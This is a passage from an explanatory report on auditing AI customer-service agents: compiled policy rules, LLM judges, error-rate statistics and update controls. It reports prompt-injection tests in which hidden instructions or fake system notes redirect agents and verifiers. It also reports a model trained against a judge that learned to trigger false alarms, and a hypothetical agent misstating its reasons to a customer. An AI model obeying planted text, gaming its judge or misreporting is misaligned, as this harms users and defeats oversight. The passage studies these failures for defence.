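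The five attempts produced many duplicate proposals. After merging these and dropping four proposals without majority support, the compiler had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked properly.

NOMOS normally uses a fairly small model that a company can run on its own computers, but a leading commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 proposals needed an argument that the tool didn't take. One of its finished rules would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools until the agent had identified the customer, but the system had no tool for identifying customers.

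The checks mostly examine one rule at a time, so they can miss conflicts between rules. Yu and colleagues wrote two rules that each blocked the tool the other required, and the software accepted the pair.

### Checking rules against past conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the company's policy. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company would want to send one. Nothing in the list of tools could reveal this mistake.

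Yu and colleagues detect the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent completed its task without any enforced rules. For each rule and tool, the software counts how many calls the rule would have refused. The faulty ban would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). A ban with the same condition on a tool that reconnects a phone line would have refused none of 44 calls. The software flags any combination of rule and tool for which at least 90% of calls would have been refused, so the company can remove the faulty ban and keep the useful one.

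No airline or retail rule reached the 90% threshold, although one refused 5 of 6 bookings. A rule that wrongly refused half of all legitimate calls would pass. A successful conversation may also contain a call that broke the policy, and refusing that call would be correct. The replay is best used to find refusals for a person to read. In the invented shop, that person could replay the new daily limit over last month's refunds and ask the compliance department about each one it would have refused.

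### Fewer violations, and one disputed clause

Yu and colleagues then ran live agents on simulated airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with and without the compiled rules. They counted how many of the calls that changed data broke the policy. To avoid checking the compiled rules against themselves, they identified violations with a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules.

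| Domain | Violations without compiled rules | Violations with compiled rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

These are large improvements, but the airline agent made only a third as many changes under the rules, and an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing. A fairer measure is the share of conversations in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. That share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for the shop.

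The starting rates depend heavily on how one reads a single clause in the airline's policy, which says that before changing a booking, the agent must list the details of the action and get an explicit "yes". If the agent lists two changes and the customer says "yes" once, the second change is a violation on a strict reading, because each change needs its own confirmation, but not on a more permissive reading, where one "yes" covers the whole list.

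The permissive reading lowers the airline's starting rate from 66.3% to 36.8%. More than a hundred violations disappear, although the agent did the same things. The rate under the compiled rules stays at 2.6%, so the improvement is still large. In the shop, the starting rate falls from 30.8% to 13.6%, and the gain in tasks completed without a violation shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues think the wording supports the strict reading, but only the airline could settle what it meant.

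They also had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 160 of the calls. It agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time, no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attributed 43 of the 77 disagreements to different readings of the confirmation clause and 30 to the model's mistakes about facts in the transcript. Three of the disagreements were violations that the hand-written retail rules had missed.

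To catch those three, the researchers added two rules to the set they used for counting violations. NOMOS had no rule for either clause, so the measured violation rate under the compiled rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent again hadn't changed. A low violation rate covers only the clauses included in the count.

Comparing two sets of rules can also miss an error that they share. The airline lets basic-economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the compiled rule blocks every use of the flight-change tool on a basic-economy booking, including these upgrades. The hand-written rule has the same error. Yu and colleagues found it only by checking blocked calls against the transcripts and the policy.

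Despite these errors, the compiled rules did not perform worse than the hand-written ones. Agents completed 47.6% of the airline tasks under the compiled rules and 42.8% under the hand-written ones. These results will be difficult to confirm independently because Yu and colleagues work for Corners, a company that has not released the compiler. However, they have published the rules and the violation checker, so outsiders can inspect those.

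### The cost to legitimate work

A rule set can prevent attacks and still be too expensive to use. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Progent's automatic version has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
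|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, automatic | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

NOMOS did better on all three measures, mainly because its rules came from a general policy. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", the request doesn't name an account, so a policy written from it can't exclude the attacker's account. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. The same rule blocks one legitimate payment, to an account number that appears only on the bill.

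The comparison is less decisive than the table suggests. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the 8.3-point difference between NOMOS and Progent when there was no attack could be due to chance, and so could NOMOS's loss compared with no protection. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after an early version blocked legitimate work. They also ran Progent with their own small model. Progent's developers reported a loss of only about three points when they tested the automatic version across the benchmark.

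The zero in the table also leaves out 8 bad outcomes among the 288 attacked runs under NOMOS. In these runs, the agent followed the hidden instructions far enough to send money to somebody already in the account's history. The attacker received nothing, but the user had not asked for the payment.

Results were much worse for an agent that handles workplace messages. It completed 90.5% of its ordinary tasks without protection, but only 14.3% with NOMOS. Much of its job is to act on names and links it finds in messages, and the rules treat these the same way as ones planted by an attacker. An automatic repair caused part of the loss. One rule needed an argument that some tools didn't take, so the compiler replaced the rule's condition with a broader one. This reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also reduced completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The company should decide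 whether to accept that trade-off, but here a table inside the compiler determined it in advance.

### What generated tests and proofs add

Other systems try to catch errors of meaning with tests. According to Yu and colleagues, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a small checking program for each tool. A model also generates examples of tool calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it, and the system turns these into tests. If the program fails a test, the model rewrites the program until it passes. Ordinary code then makes every compliance decision while the agent works.

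Tests of this kind can reveal errors that NOMOS's structural checks can't, such as a limit of $10,000 where the policy specifies $1,000. They require extra model calls, but only while the model is writing the rules. They also cover only the examples the model generated, and a model that misreads a clause may repeat the error in its tests. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds that the checking programs don't have access to the conversation, so they can't check whether the customer said "yes". That would prevent them from checking the clause that caused the most trouble in the airline test.

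*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that the code meets a formal specification. The system first looks for ambiguities in the policy and asks the user about them. A language model then writes both the code and the specification, and the system runs generated tests. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification for every possible input. If the proof fails, Nagini returns an error or a counterexample, and the model revises its work.

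The specification has the form

{P} code {Q},

which means that if condition P is true when the code starts, the code will finish and condition Q will then be true. For the invented shop's daily limit, they could be:

- P: the requested amount is above zero, and the total already refunded today is zero or more.
- Q: if the answer is "allow", the amount plus today's total is at most $1,000.

A proof of this covers every amount and every total, including combinations a tester might miss, so it gives more assurance than any finite set of tests. If the code compared only the requested amount with $1,000 and ignored the earlier refunds, Nagini should find a counterexample.

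For this extra assurance, a person or a model has to write a formal specification for every policy, and the company needs a verifier that can handle the code. While the agent works, Miculicich and colleagues also use a language model to extract the code's inputs from the agent's data. Each check therefore still depends on a model, which adds delay and a risk of error.

### Why a proof can't show that the code means what the policy means

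Nagini would accept a program that refuses every refund, because Q in the specification above restricts only the answer "allow". The specification also has to state when the code must allow a refund, which is easy to forget because the written policy is mostly a list of limits.

Like FORGE's guarantee, the proof assumes that the inputs are true. If the language model extracts today's total as $0 instead of $800, the code will apply the policy correctly to the wrong total and allow the third $400 refund.

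Errors are hardest to find when the specification itself misreads the policy. Suppose the compliance team meant "a day" to be any period of 24 hours, but the model took it to end at midnight. The model would write that meaning into both the specification and the code, and the proof would succeed because it checks the code against the specification, not against the written policy. The system built by Miculicich and colleagues reduces this risk by asking the user about ambiguities, but if no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself. The invented shop could then have a definition of "day" that nobody in compliance had seen.

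A human reviewer therefore has to compare the specification with what the policy's owner meant. Asking "Is this rule correct?" will probably get a quick yes. It is better to ask about cases in which two readings give different answers. For the invented shop's daily limit, these could include:

| Open question | Case to put to the policy's owner |
|---|---|
| Does a day end at midnight? | $500 at 23:00, $500 at 23:30 and $100 at 00:30 |
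| Is a customer a person or an account? | One person receives $800 on each of two accounts |
| Does store credit count as a refund? | $800 in refunds and $300 in store credit |
| Does a refund count when the shop approves it or when it pays? | The shop pays $1,200 on Tuesday, of which it approved $400 on Monday |

The answers can become permanent tests, and the company should keep them with the rule so that an auditor can later see who chose which interpretation.

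The usual checks of a rule set still apply, such as reading the code behind a condition like `user_confirmed` and looking for policy clauses that have no rule. In the airline test, NOMOS produced rules from only six of the policy's eight sections. Reviewers also need to check automatic repairs, because a repair can widen a rule.

Software can check the rest, including syntax, missing fields and rules that block themselves. The reviewer needs to know the business, and different clauses may need different reviewers. The ten medical rules that Hong and colleagues left uncoded would need a reviewer who knows which dosage units go with which drug.

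## How are decisions reviewed when code cannot settle them?

Some policy clauses can't be written as code, however well the reviewer knows the business. About a quarter of the requirements in the three policies that Hong and colleagues examined were of this kind. For these, a person or another model has to read the case and judge it.

The invented shop might have four such rules. One requires the agent to treat customers fairly. Suppose two customers both report a late parcel, and the agent refunds the one who writes fluent English and refuses the other. Neither decision breaks a limit, so somebody has to compare the two cases and decide they were alike to find the unfairness. Another rule requires refunds to be in proportion to the problem. If the agent refunded a whole $400 order because one $20 mug arrived chipped, the policy engine would allow it because the refund is below the $500 limit.

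The shop also requires honest explanations. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because of the daily limit but tells the customer that the bank rejected it. The real reason is in the log, but comparing it with a freely worded message takes some understanding of language. The agent is also allowed to accept a return after the usual 30 days if there is a good reason. Suppose it does so for a customer who writes that she was in hospital. Wang and colleagues distinguish between influence and support. Her message clearly influenced the decision, but whether it supported an exception depends on how much proof the shop expects.

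### How a model reviews a decision

An LLM judge is a language model that assesses the output or conduct of another model. The company gives it a rubric, which breaks the rule into questions. "Does the reason in the agent's message match the reason in the policy engine's log?" is easier to answer, and easier for a person to check afterwards, than "Was the agent honest?", which is too vague. For proportionality, the questions could be how much of the order was damaged and how much of the price the agent refunded.

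The judge also needs evidence, including the conversation, the tool results and the relevant policy text. To assess fairness, it also needs comparable cases. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because the agent may be wrong about what happened. For each question, the judge answers "met", "not met" or "cannot tell" and cites the entries that support its answer. A person then reviews the cases that the judge marked as failing or couldn't decide, any case with serious consequences, and a random sample of those it passed. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the judge's prompt and output so that an auditor can inspect the check.

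In *PolicyGuard*, when an agent proposes a tool call that would change data, a second model reviews the call before it runs. This model receives the call, the written policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. It is instructed to accept only facts that a tool result confirms, not the user's claims.

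The second model needed to see the conversation because 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on what somebody said or on an earlier tool result. When it could not see the conversation, the agent completed none of 104 runs that required a change. With the full system, the share of airline tasks that agents got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the retail and telecom tests, the gain was only one task in 114.

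The verifiers were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. One accepted the agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, but the payment system then rejected the card. Another rejected a customer's reply that began with "yes" and clearly approved both the changes and the payment, because it contained more than that one word. In addition, *PolicyGuard* checks only tool calls, not the agent's written promises.

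Yu and colleagues built their own version of this verifier and compared it with their compiled rules. The average run took 37.1 seconds with the verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the rules. The verifier made 347 model calls in 250 runs, while the rules needed none. Task success did not differ significantly, except when a locally run model did the verifying, where it was clearly lower than with the rules. For an audit after the event, the delay matters much less than the cost of the calls.

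*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) divides the work between a model and formal logic. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic. When the protected agent proposes an action, the system looks up the rules for that type of action. Models and search tools decide whether each condition in them is true, and ordinary software checks the logic. Some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, so each has a weight learned from labelled examples. The system allows the action only if acting scores at least as well as not acting, within a margin the company sets.

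The researchers tested it on recorded web-agent runs. Some runs were unsafe because they had planted false material in the agent's memory or in the web page. Human annotators reviewed every label. The ranges below cover both kinds of attack.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Broken rules identified | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 s |
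| GPT-4o with one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 s |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 s |

The single prompt was poor at naming the broken rule, even though about three-quarters of its verdicts were correct. Asking about one rule at a time identified far more broken rules but doubled the false alarms. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the violations came from attacks, so the percentages may not apply to a newer model or to ordinary mistakes in customer service.

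### How often judges agree with people

Other studies compare judges directly with human labels, with very different results. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, two annotators each labelled 50 runs against explicit criteria, and the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the criteria. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 100 runs and found 89% agreement on the answer's quality, 83% on its faithfulness and 81% on its usefulness.

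Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If 98% of decisions are compliant, a judge that clears everything agrees with people 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In *iPrefBench* it was 0.89.

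It was only 0.084 in *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to an auditor's problem. *PROBE* tested a simulated flight-booking agent against 20 rules. Code could check 16 of them. The other four seemed to need judgment, such as whether the agent had suggested a round trip when appropriate, so the researchers used a judge. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases by hand, and the judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of them.

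The judge's flags were the main problem. When it flagged the agent for not mentioning premium options, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 18% for leaks of internal prices, 12% for missing round-trip suggestions, and zero for missing confirmations. Until then, the researchers had checked only that the judge was consistent with itself, which it could be while repeating the same mistake.

Explicit criteria probably explain part of the gap between 95.7% and 39.6%, but the studies also used different judges, tasks and ways of choosing cases. A company can't take either number as an estimate for its own judge.

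In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 customer service conversations for an airline, a healthcare company and an insurer. They secretly altered some of the agent's guidelines so that it would break the real ones. The alterations, not human reviewers, therefore determined what was labelled a violation. GPT-5 detected between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the business, and Gemini 3 Pro between 91% and 95%. But conversations typically had about 17 turns, and GPT-5 judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of them. The researchers had deliberately kept violations that another judge missed, so ordinary ones may be easier to detect.

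The researchers also read GPT-5's mistakes. Its most common error was to apply the wrong guideline to a turn. Otherwise, it tended to be too strict with agents that had complied, such as by demanding exact wording that no guideline required, or too lenient with agents that hadn't, such as by accepting one that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person. A much smaller model, trained on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations, detected more violations than GPT-5 in all three businesses. Newer general models have replaced GPT-5, but a company with enough labelled cases may still do better with a specialised judge.

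### Correcting the count for an imperfect judge

Suppose the invented shop's judge reviews 10,000 decisions in a month and flags 300 of them, or 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw rate from an imperfect judge is generally biased, so it would be wrong to report that 3% of decisions broke the policy. To correct the rate, the shop needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of violations it flags) and specificity (the share of compliant decisions it clears). Suppose these are 80% and 98%.

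If the true violation rate is p, the flags come partly from violations and partly from compliant decisions:

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1)

= 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%.

In whole decisions, the result looks roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
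|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Compliant decisions | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only about one in three flags is a real violation. The judge wrongly flags just 2% of compliant decisions, but there are so many compliant decisions that these false flags outnumber the violations.

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when violations are rare. If the judge clears 99% of compliant decisions, the estimate rises to 2.5%. If it clears 97%, false alarms alone would explain every flag, and the estimate falls to zero. Suppose the shop measured specificity on 200 decisions that people had labeled compliant, and the judge flagged four of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%, so the true violation rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%.

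The organisation has to measure both error rates on its own cases, because they depend on the policy, the agent and the kind of violation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to report both rates with confidence intervals. It also warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's answers hold for another's. If the shop replaces the model behind its agent, it should measure both rates again.

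Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure. A company that reviews only flagged cases learns how many flags are correct, but not how many violations the judge missed. To learn that, it has to read some of the cleared cases too.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the shop's staff read 300 of the 9,700 cleared decisions, chosen at random, and find no violation. This is good news, but it doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of the decisions are violations, the chance of drawing n decisions without finding one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

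(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of 300 cleared decisions contains no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate among all cleared decisions is 1%. At that rate, about one sample of this size in twenty would still contain none.

A 1% bound allows up to 97 missed violations in 9,700 decisions. If the judge missed that many and correctly flagged 103, its sensitivity would be about 51%, so a sample of 300 with no violations is too small to confirm the 80% in the example. To lower the bound to 0.1%, staff would have to read 3,000 decisions without finding a violation. The calculation assumes that they recognise every violation they see. If they miss one in five, the bound for 300 decisions rises from 1% to 1.25%.

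A random sample is a poor way to check rare actions with serious consequences. If 20 of the 10,000 decisions closed a customer's account, a random sample of 300 has a better than even chance of including none of them. The shop should review all 20, which takes little time. If there were too many to review, it should draw a separate sample of them. It should report these results separately, because one wrongly closed account may matter more than fifty refunds that were slightly too generous.

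The 3/n formula also assumes that the auditor draws each decision independently. Decisions in one conversation tend to go right or wrong together, so reading 30 whole conversations with ten decisions each may be quicker but gives less information than 300 independent draws. A common adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per conversation and ρ measures how alike those decisions are, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.2, the 300 decisions count as about 107 independent ones and the bound is nearly 3%, rising to about 10% when ρ is 1 and they count as only 30.

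Drawing individual decisions at random avoids this problem when reviewing the current month's decisions, but not when predicting the next month's. A faulty software release could make every refund wrong for a day, and no number of correct decisions from before the release would reveal that. The auditor also has to sample the right unit. The three invented $400 refunds broke the daily limit only when added together, so to check that limit, the shop should sample all of a customer's refunds for a day as one unit.

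### How reliable the human reviewers are

All these calculations treat the human label as correct. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs of phone agents as successes or failures, with two to four students on each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students resolved disagreements by discussion. Successes and failures were about equally common, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. Judging whether a task succeeded is simpler than judging whether a refund was proportionate.

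Mishra and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.985, but they had also written the study, so they presumably shared an understanding of the rules. A lawyer and a customer-service manager at the invented shop might read the rules differently. Even Yan's two security practitioners applied different standards to the same rules. Such disagreement often means the policy is unclear, and the shop should then decide what the policy means before it blames the agent or the judge.

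Reviewers may also defer to the judge, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias and have studied in pilots, doctors and others. The figures in the worked example would encourage this, because a reviewer who approved every cleared decision without reading it would be right 99.7% of the time. With flagged decisions, fatigue could have the opposite effect and lead reviewers to dismiss the judge's warnings. A reviewer who dismissed all 300 would be right about two times in three, so after a few weeks of false alarms, dismissing them may begin to seem reasonable.

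Direct measurements of either effect in people who review AI agents seem scarce. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions, which might suggest fatigue, but they also interrupt more often and may have learned when to pay attention.

A company could copy some safeguards from study designs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using the same evidence as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) checked its annotators' labels against labels that a reviewer had made before seeing theirs. The invented shop could hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. It could also add known violations to the queue to measure how many its staff catch, and whether they catch fewer at the end of a long shift.

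### Should models audit models?

The first reason to use LLM judges is the number of decisions to review. At five minutes each, people would need more than 800 hours to review 10,000 decisions. Ordinary code is even faster than an LLM, but it can't interpret a conversation, and it also makes mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs of web agents and found that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tended to undercount successes.

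Critics reply that related models may share blind spots. Two judges that each miss 20% of violations will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but the full 20% if they miss the same ones. In *PolicyGuard*, one model call wrote checklists from the airline's policy and a second call checked them for errors. The researchers then compared the result with the policy themselves and found that it left out one requirement and gave the free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. *PolicyGuard* concludes that agreement between models is not independent validation. For the same reason, the fact that a second judge largely agreed with the first in *iPrefBench* shows that the verdicts are stable, not that they are correct.

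Using a judge from another company may help a little. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own model family did, but on only 32 runs. A separate reviewer can help even if it is the same model. In the *PolicyGuard* test, GPT 5.4 got 46% of the 50 airline tasks right in all four attempts. This rose to 50% when the agent reviewed its own calls, and to 58%, a difference of four more tasks, when a separate copy of the model reviewed them with the same policy and checklist. Different evidence is probably a better safeguard than a different model. A judge from any company can catch an agent's false statement about a balance if it has access to the payment ledger.

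A judge also reads text that other people wrote, and some of it may be meant to influence the verdict. *PolicyGuard* tested three attacks: a false claim that a supervisor had given approval, a false claim that the customer's identity had been verified, and a fake system note inside a tool result. Without attacks, the agent with the verifier handled all 24 tasks with forbidden requests correctly in all four attempts. Under the three attacks, it did so for 21, 23 and 22 tasks, compared with 16 to 18 for an agent without the verifier. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using the model only to extract facts and leaving the decision to fixed rules. For the honesty rule, a model could extract the reason that the agent gave the customer, and ordinary code could compare it with the reason in the log. A planted message could still distort the extraction, but it could no longer influence the verdict directly.

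A model can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training, even when no one is attacking the judge. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to provoke violations in the flight-booking agent and rewarded it partly on the judge's verdicts. During one training run, the judge's flags for missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but an exact check by code confirmed none of them, so the model had only become better at triggering false alarms.

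The most general objection is that somebody must then audit the judge, and perhaps the judge's auditor as well. In practice, the auditing can stop at a sample of cases that people have labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge can make mistakes as long as the company knows roughly how often and in which direction. But this works only while the labelled cases resemble the current ones. If a company labels cases once a year but updates its agent every month, it will correct its figures using error rates measured on an agent it no longer uses.

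## How is an agent that keeps changing kept under review?

A company can change its agent in many ways besides retraining the model. In the invented shop, an engineer might rewrite the prompt that controls how the harness summarises conversations, or a manager might upload a new returns policy for the agent to consult. The agent can also change its own later behaviour by saving a note about a customer. Any of these could alter a refund decision, and each leaves different evidence. (The weights in the first row are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

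| What changes | Invented example | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The shop trains its agent on last month's conversations | A fingerprint of the weights and a reference to the training data |
| The supplier's model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same product name | The exact version that answered each request |
| Prompts, tools or other parts of the harness | The agent gets a store-credit tool | The version of the code and settings |
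| Documents the agent retrieves | Compliance uploads a new returns policy | A fingerprint of each document the agent read |
| Memory | The agent notes that a customer "qualifies for exceptions" | The entry, its source and the version that wrote it |

A supplier's update is the easiest change to miss, because the shop itself has changed nothing. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the law firm Polsinelli advises banks to require notice of material changes in their contracts, because a supplier can switch the underlying model under an old contract. If the supplier offers dated versions of its model, the shop can also request one by name. Running the same test conversations every day would help reveal an unannounced change, although normal variation between runs would hide a small one.

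Changes to the harness can matter as much as changes to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a common programming benchmark in which the same model's results varied more between harnesses than results did across the top thirty entries. The entries differed in other ways too, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. In another study they cite, changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. A supplier's own test results are therefore weak evidence of how a new model will behave in the shop's harness.

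### What an audit opinion covers

An audit of Tuesday's refunds remains valid after the agent is updated, because it concerns payments already made. But an opinion that the agent generally follows policy is based on a sample of decisions by one combination of model, prompts, tools, documents and memory, and nobody has sampled the new combination. The auditor should therefore list the versions examined and say which changes would require another review.

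Some conclusions still hold after an update. If the $1,000 daily limit is in the policy engine and the shop changes only the model, the engine will apply the limit as before. The auditor would still need to check that every refund passes through the engine. The auditor would also need a new sample to conclude that the agent still gives customers honest reasons, because that depends on the model.

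The log also has to show which version of the agent made each decision. Suppose the shop lets only approved versions issue refunds. If no entry identifies the version, then under Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1, whether the shop followed this rule is undecidable from the record.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the invented shop wants to stop the harness from dropping the daily limit when it summarises a conversation, as it did at noon on that Tuesday. An engineer proposes a new summary prompt, stating what will change, what problem it should fix and which decisions it could affect.

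The shop then creates a lineage record, which links the new version to its predecessor and lists every difference between them. Here, only the prompt should differ. If the record also lists a newer model, somebody has combined two changes, and a test of the new version won't show which one mattered. If the weights had been retrained, the record would also identify the training data and the grader.

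The shop then tests the old and new versions several times each on the same fixed set of cases, including the conversation that led to the three refunds. Fixed cases show whether the update has broken something that used to work. But engineers who see the same cases for months will start to write prompts that suit those cases, so the shop also needs fresh ones, such as recent conversations the engineers haven't read.

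Someone other than the engineer reviews the results and approves the release. The approval should contain the fingerprint of the exact version tested. Otherwise the engineer could make a small correction after the tests, and the shop would release an untested version.

The shop first uses the new version for a random 5% of its customers, which covers about 500 of its 10,000 decisions a month. If the violation rate rose from 1.0% to 1.8%, the shop would expect nine violations a month instead of five, a difference too small to notice reliably. The limited release mainly protects against a much worse failure, such as an agent that refunds every order.

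If the early results are acceptable, the shop extends the release and keeps sampling decisions. It should write down beforehand what would make it withdraw the version, because after a bad week it may be tempted to play down the violations.

Withdrawing a version can be difficult. The shop can easily restore the old prompt, but that doesn't reverse refunds already sent. The withdrawn version may also have saved false notes about customers, which the old version will read. The shop can find and remove these notes only if it recorded which version wrote each one. If the update came from a supplier, the old model may no longer be available, so the shop needs another fallback, such as sending refund requests to its staff.

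### A record of versions and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log of a model's history. In one of its hypothetical cases, a bank's AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to establish which version was in use, what its prompts were and who approved it, but the evidence is scattered across emails, configuration files and experiment-tracking tools.

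Their log would put these events in one sequence:

| Stage | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | Dataset registered, training started, evaluation completed |
| Release | Deployment completed, release extended, settings changed |
| Operation | Request received, safety filter triggered, incident opened |
| Human decisions | Approval, waiver, attestation |

A waiver permits an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that a dataset's licence permits its use. For every human decision, the log records who made it, why, what it applies to and any conditions. A company can then program checks on the order of logged events, such as requiring an approval before each deployment.

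Every entry also includes the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The entries form a hash chain. A supplier that won't share its full log can publish a signed reference with the model version and file fingerprints, so customers can at least connect their own records to the supplier's.

Ojewale and colleagues have released a small program that implements part of this. Replaying its hash chain isn't enough to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, although they say it is, and signatures are optional in their design. They haven't studied how companies or auditors use the log.

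For agents, the log's main omission is a record of their actions, since it covers tool use only as a setting. It could show that the shop gave its agent a refund tool on 3 March and that a manager approved this, but it has no event type for the refund at 15:15 or for a note saved to memory. It does record requests to the model and the model's responses, but normally as fingerprints, which don't reveal the amount or the customer. The shop would therefore need a separate log of actions that uses the same deployment identifier. An auditor could then trace the third refund to the version that issued it and to whoever approved that version.

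### Did the update make things worse?

Suppose the invented shop's staff check a random sample of 2,000 decisions before an update and find 20 violations (1.0%). Afterwards they check another 2,000 and find 36 (1.8%). If the update made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate is 56 in 4,000, or 1.4%. The usual test divides the observed difference by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance:

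z = (0.018 − 0.010) / √(0.014 × 0.986 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 2.15.

If the violation rate had not really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the rate rose. The size of the rise is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.53 percentage points, or 7 to 153 extra violations a month for a shop that makes 10,000 decisions a month.

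The test doesn't show that the update caused the rise. The second sample may come from the weeks after a holiday, when customers return more goods and the cases are harder. The reviewers may also have become stricter. If the shop runs both versions in the same weeks, assigns customers to them at random and hides the version from the reviewers, these explanations become much less likely.

The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent. If each sample contains three decisions from every conversation, and decisions within a conversation are correlated at the level assumed earlier (ρ = 0.2), z falls to about 1.82, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

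Testing after every update makes false alarms more likely over time. If the shop uses that threshold and draws new samples for each of 12 harmless updates in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly updates it is 93%. Engineers who investigate several false alarms may reasonably start to ignore later ones.

The shop could lower the yearly risk of a false alarm to 5% by dividing the allowed error among the 12 tests, which raises the threshold to about 2.87. The example's 2.15 would then not count as an alarm. But if the true rate had risen from 1.0% to 1.8%, a test on 2,000 decisions from each version would detect the rise only about 24% of the time at the stricter threshold, and about 60% of the time at the ordinary one. To detect it 80% of the time, the shop would need roughly 5,900 decisions from each version at the stricter threshold, or 3,400 at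 the ordinary one.

The shop should probably treat the first alarm as a reason to check again. If both versions are still running, it can draw new samples from each. A false alarm would recur in the same direction only about one time in forty. A clear and serious violation, such as a single refund of $50,000, is enough reason to stop a release without a statistical test.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. Suppose each of 12 updates raises the violation rate by 0.1 points. The first increase, from 1.0% to 1.1%, gives a z of about 0.3 in samples of 2,000, and nobody would notice it. By the end of the year the rate is 2.2%, and a comparison with the original version gives a z of about 3.0. The shop should keep the original results as a fixed baseline.

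### Memory as learning without retraining

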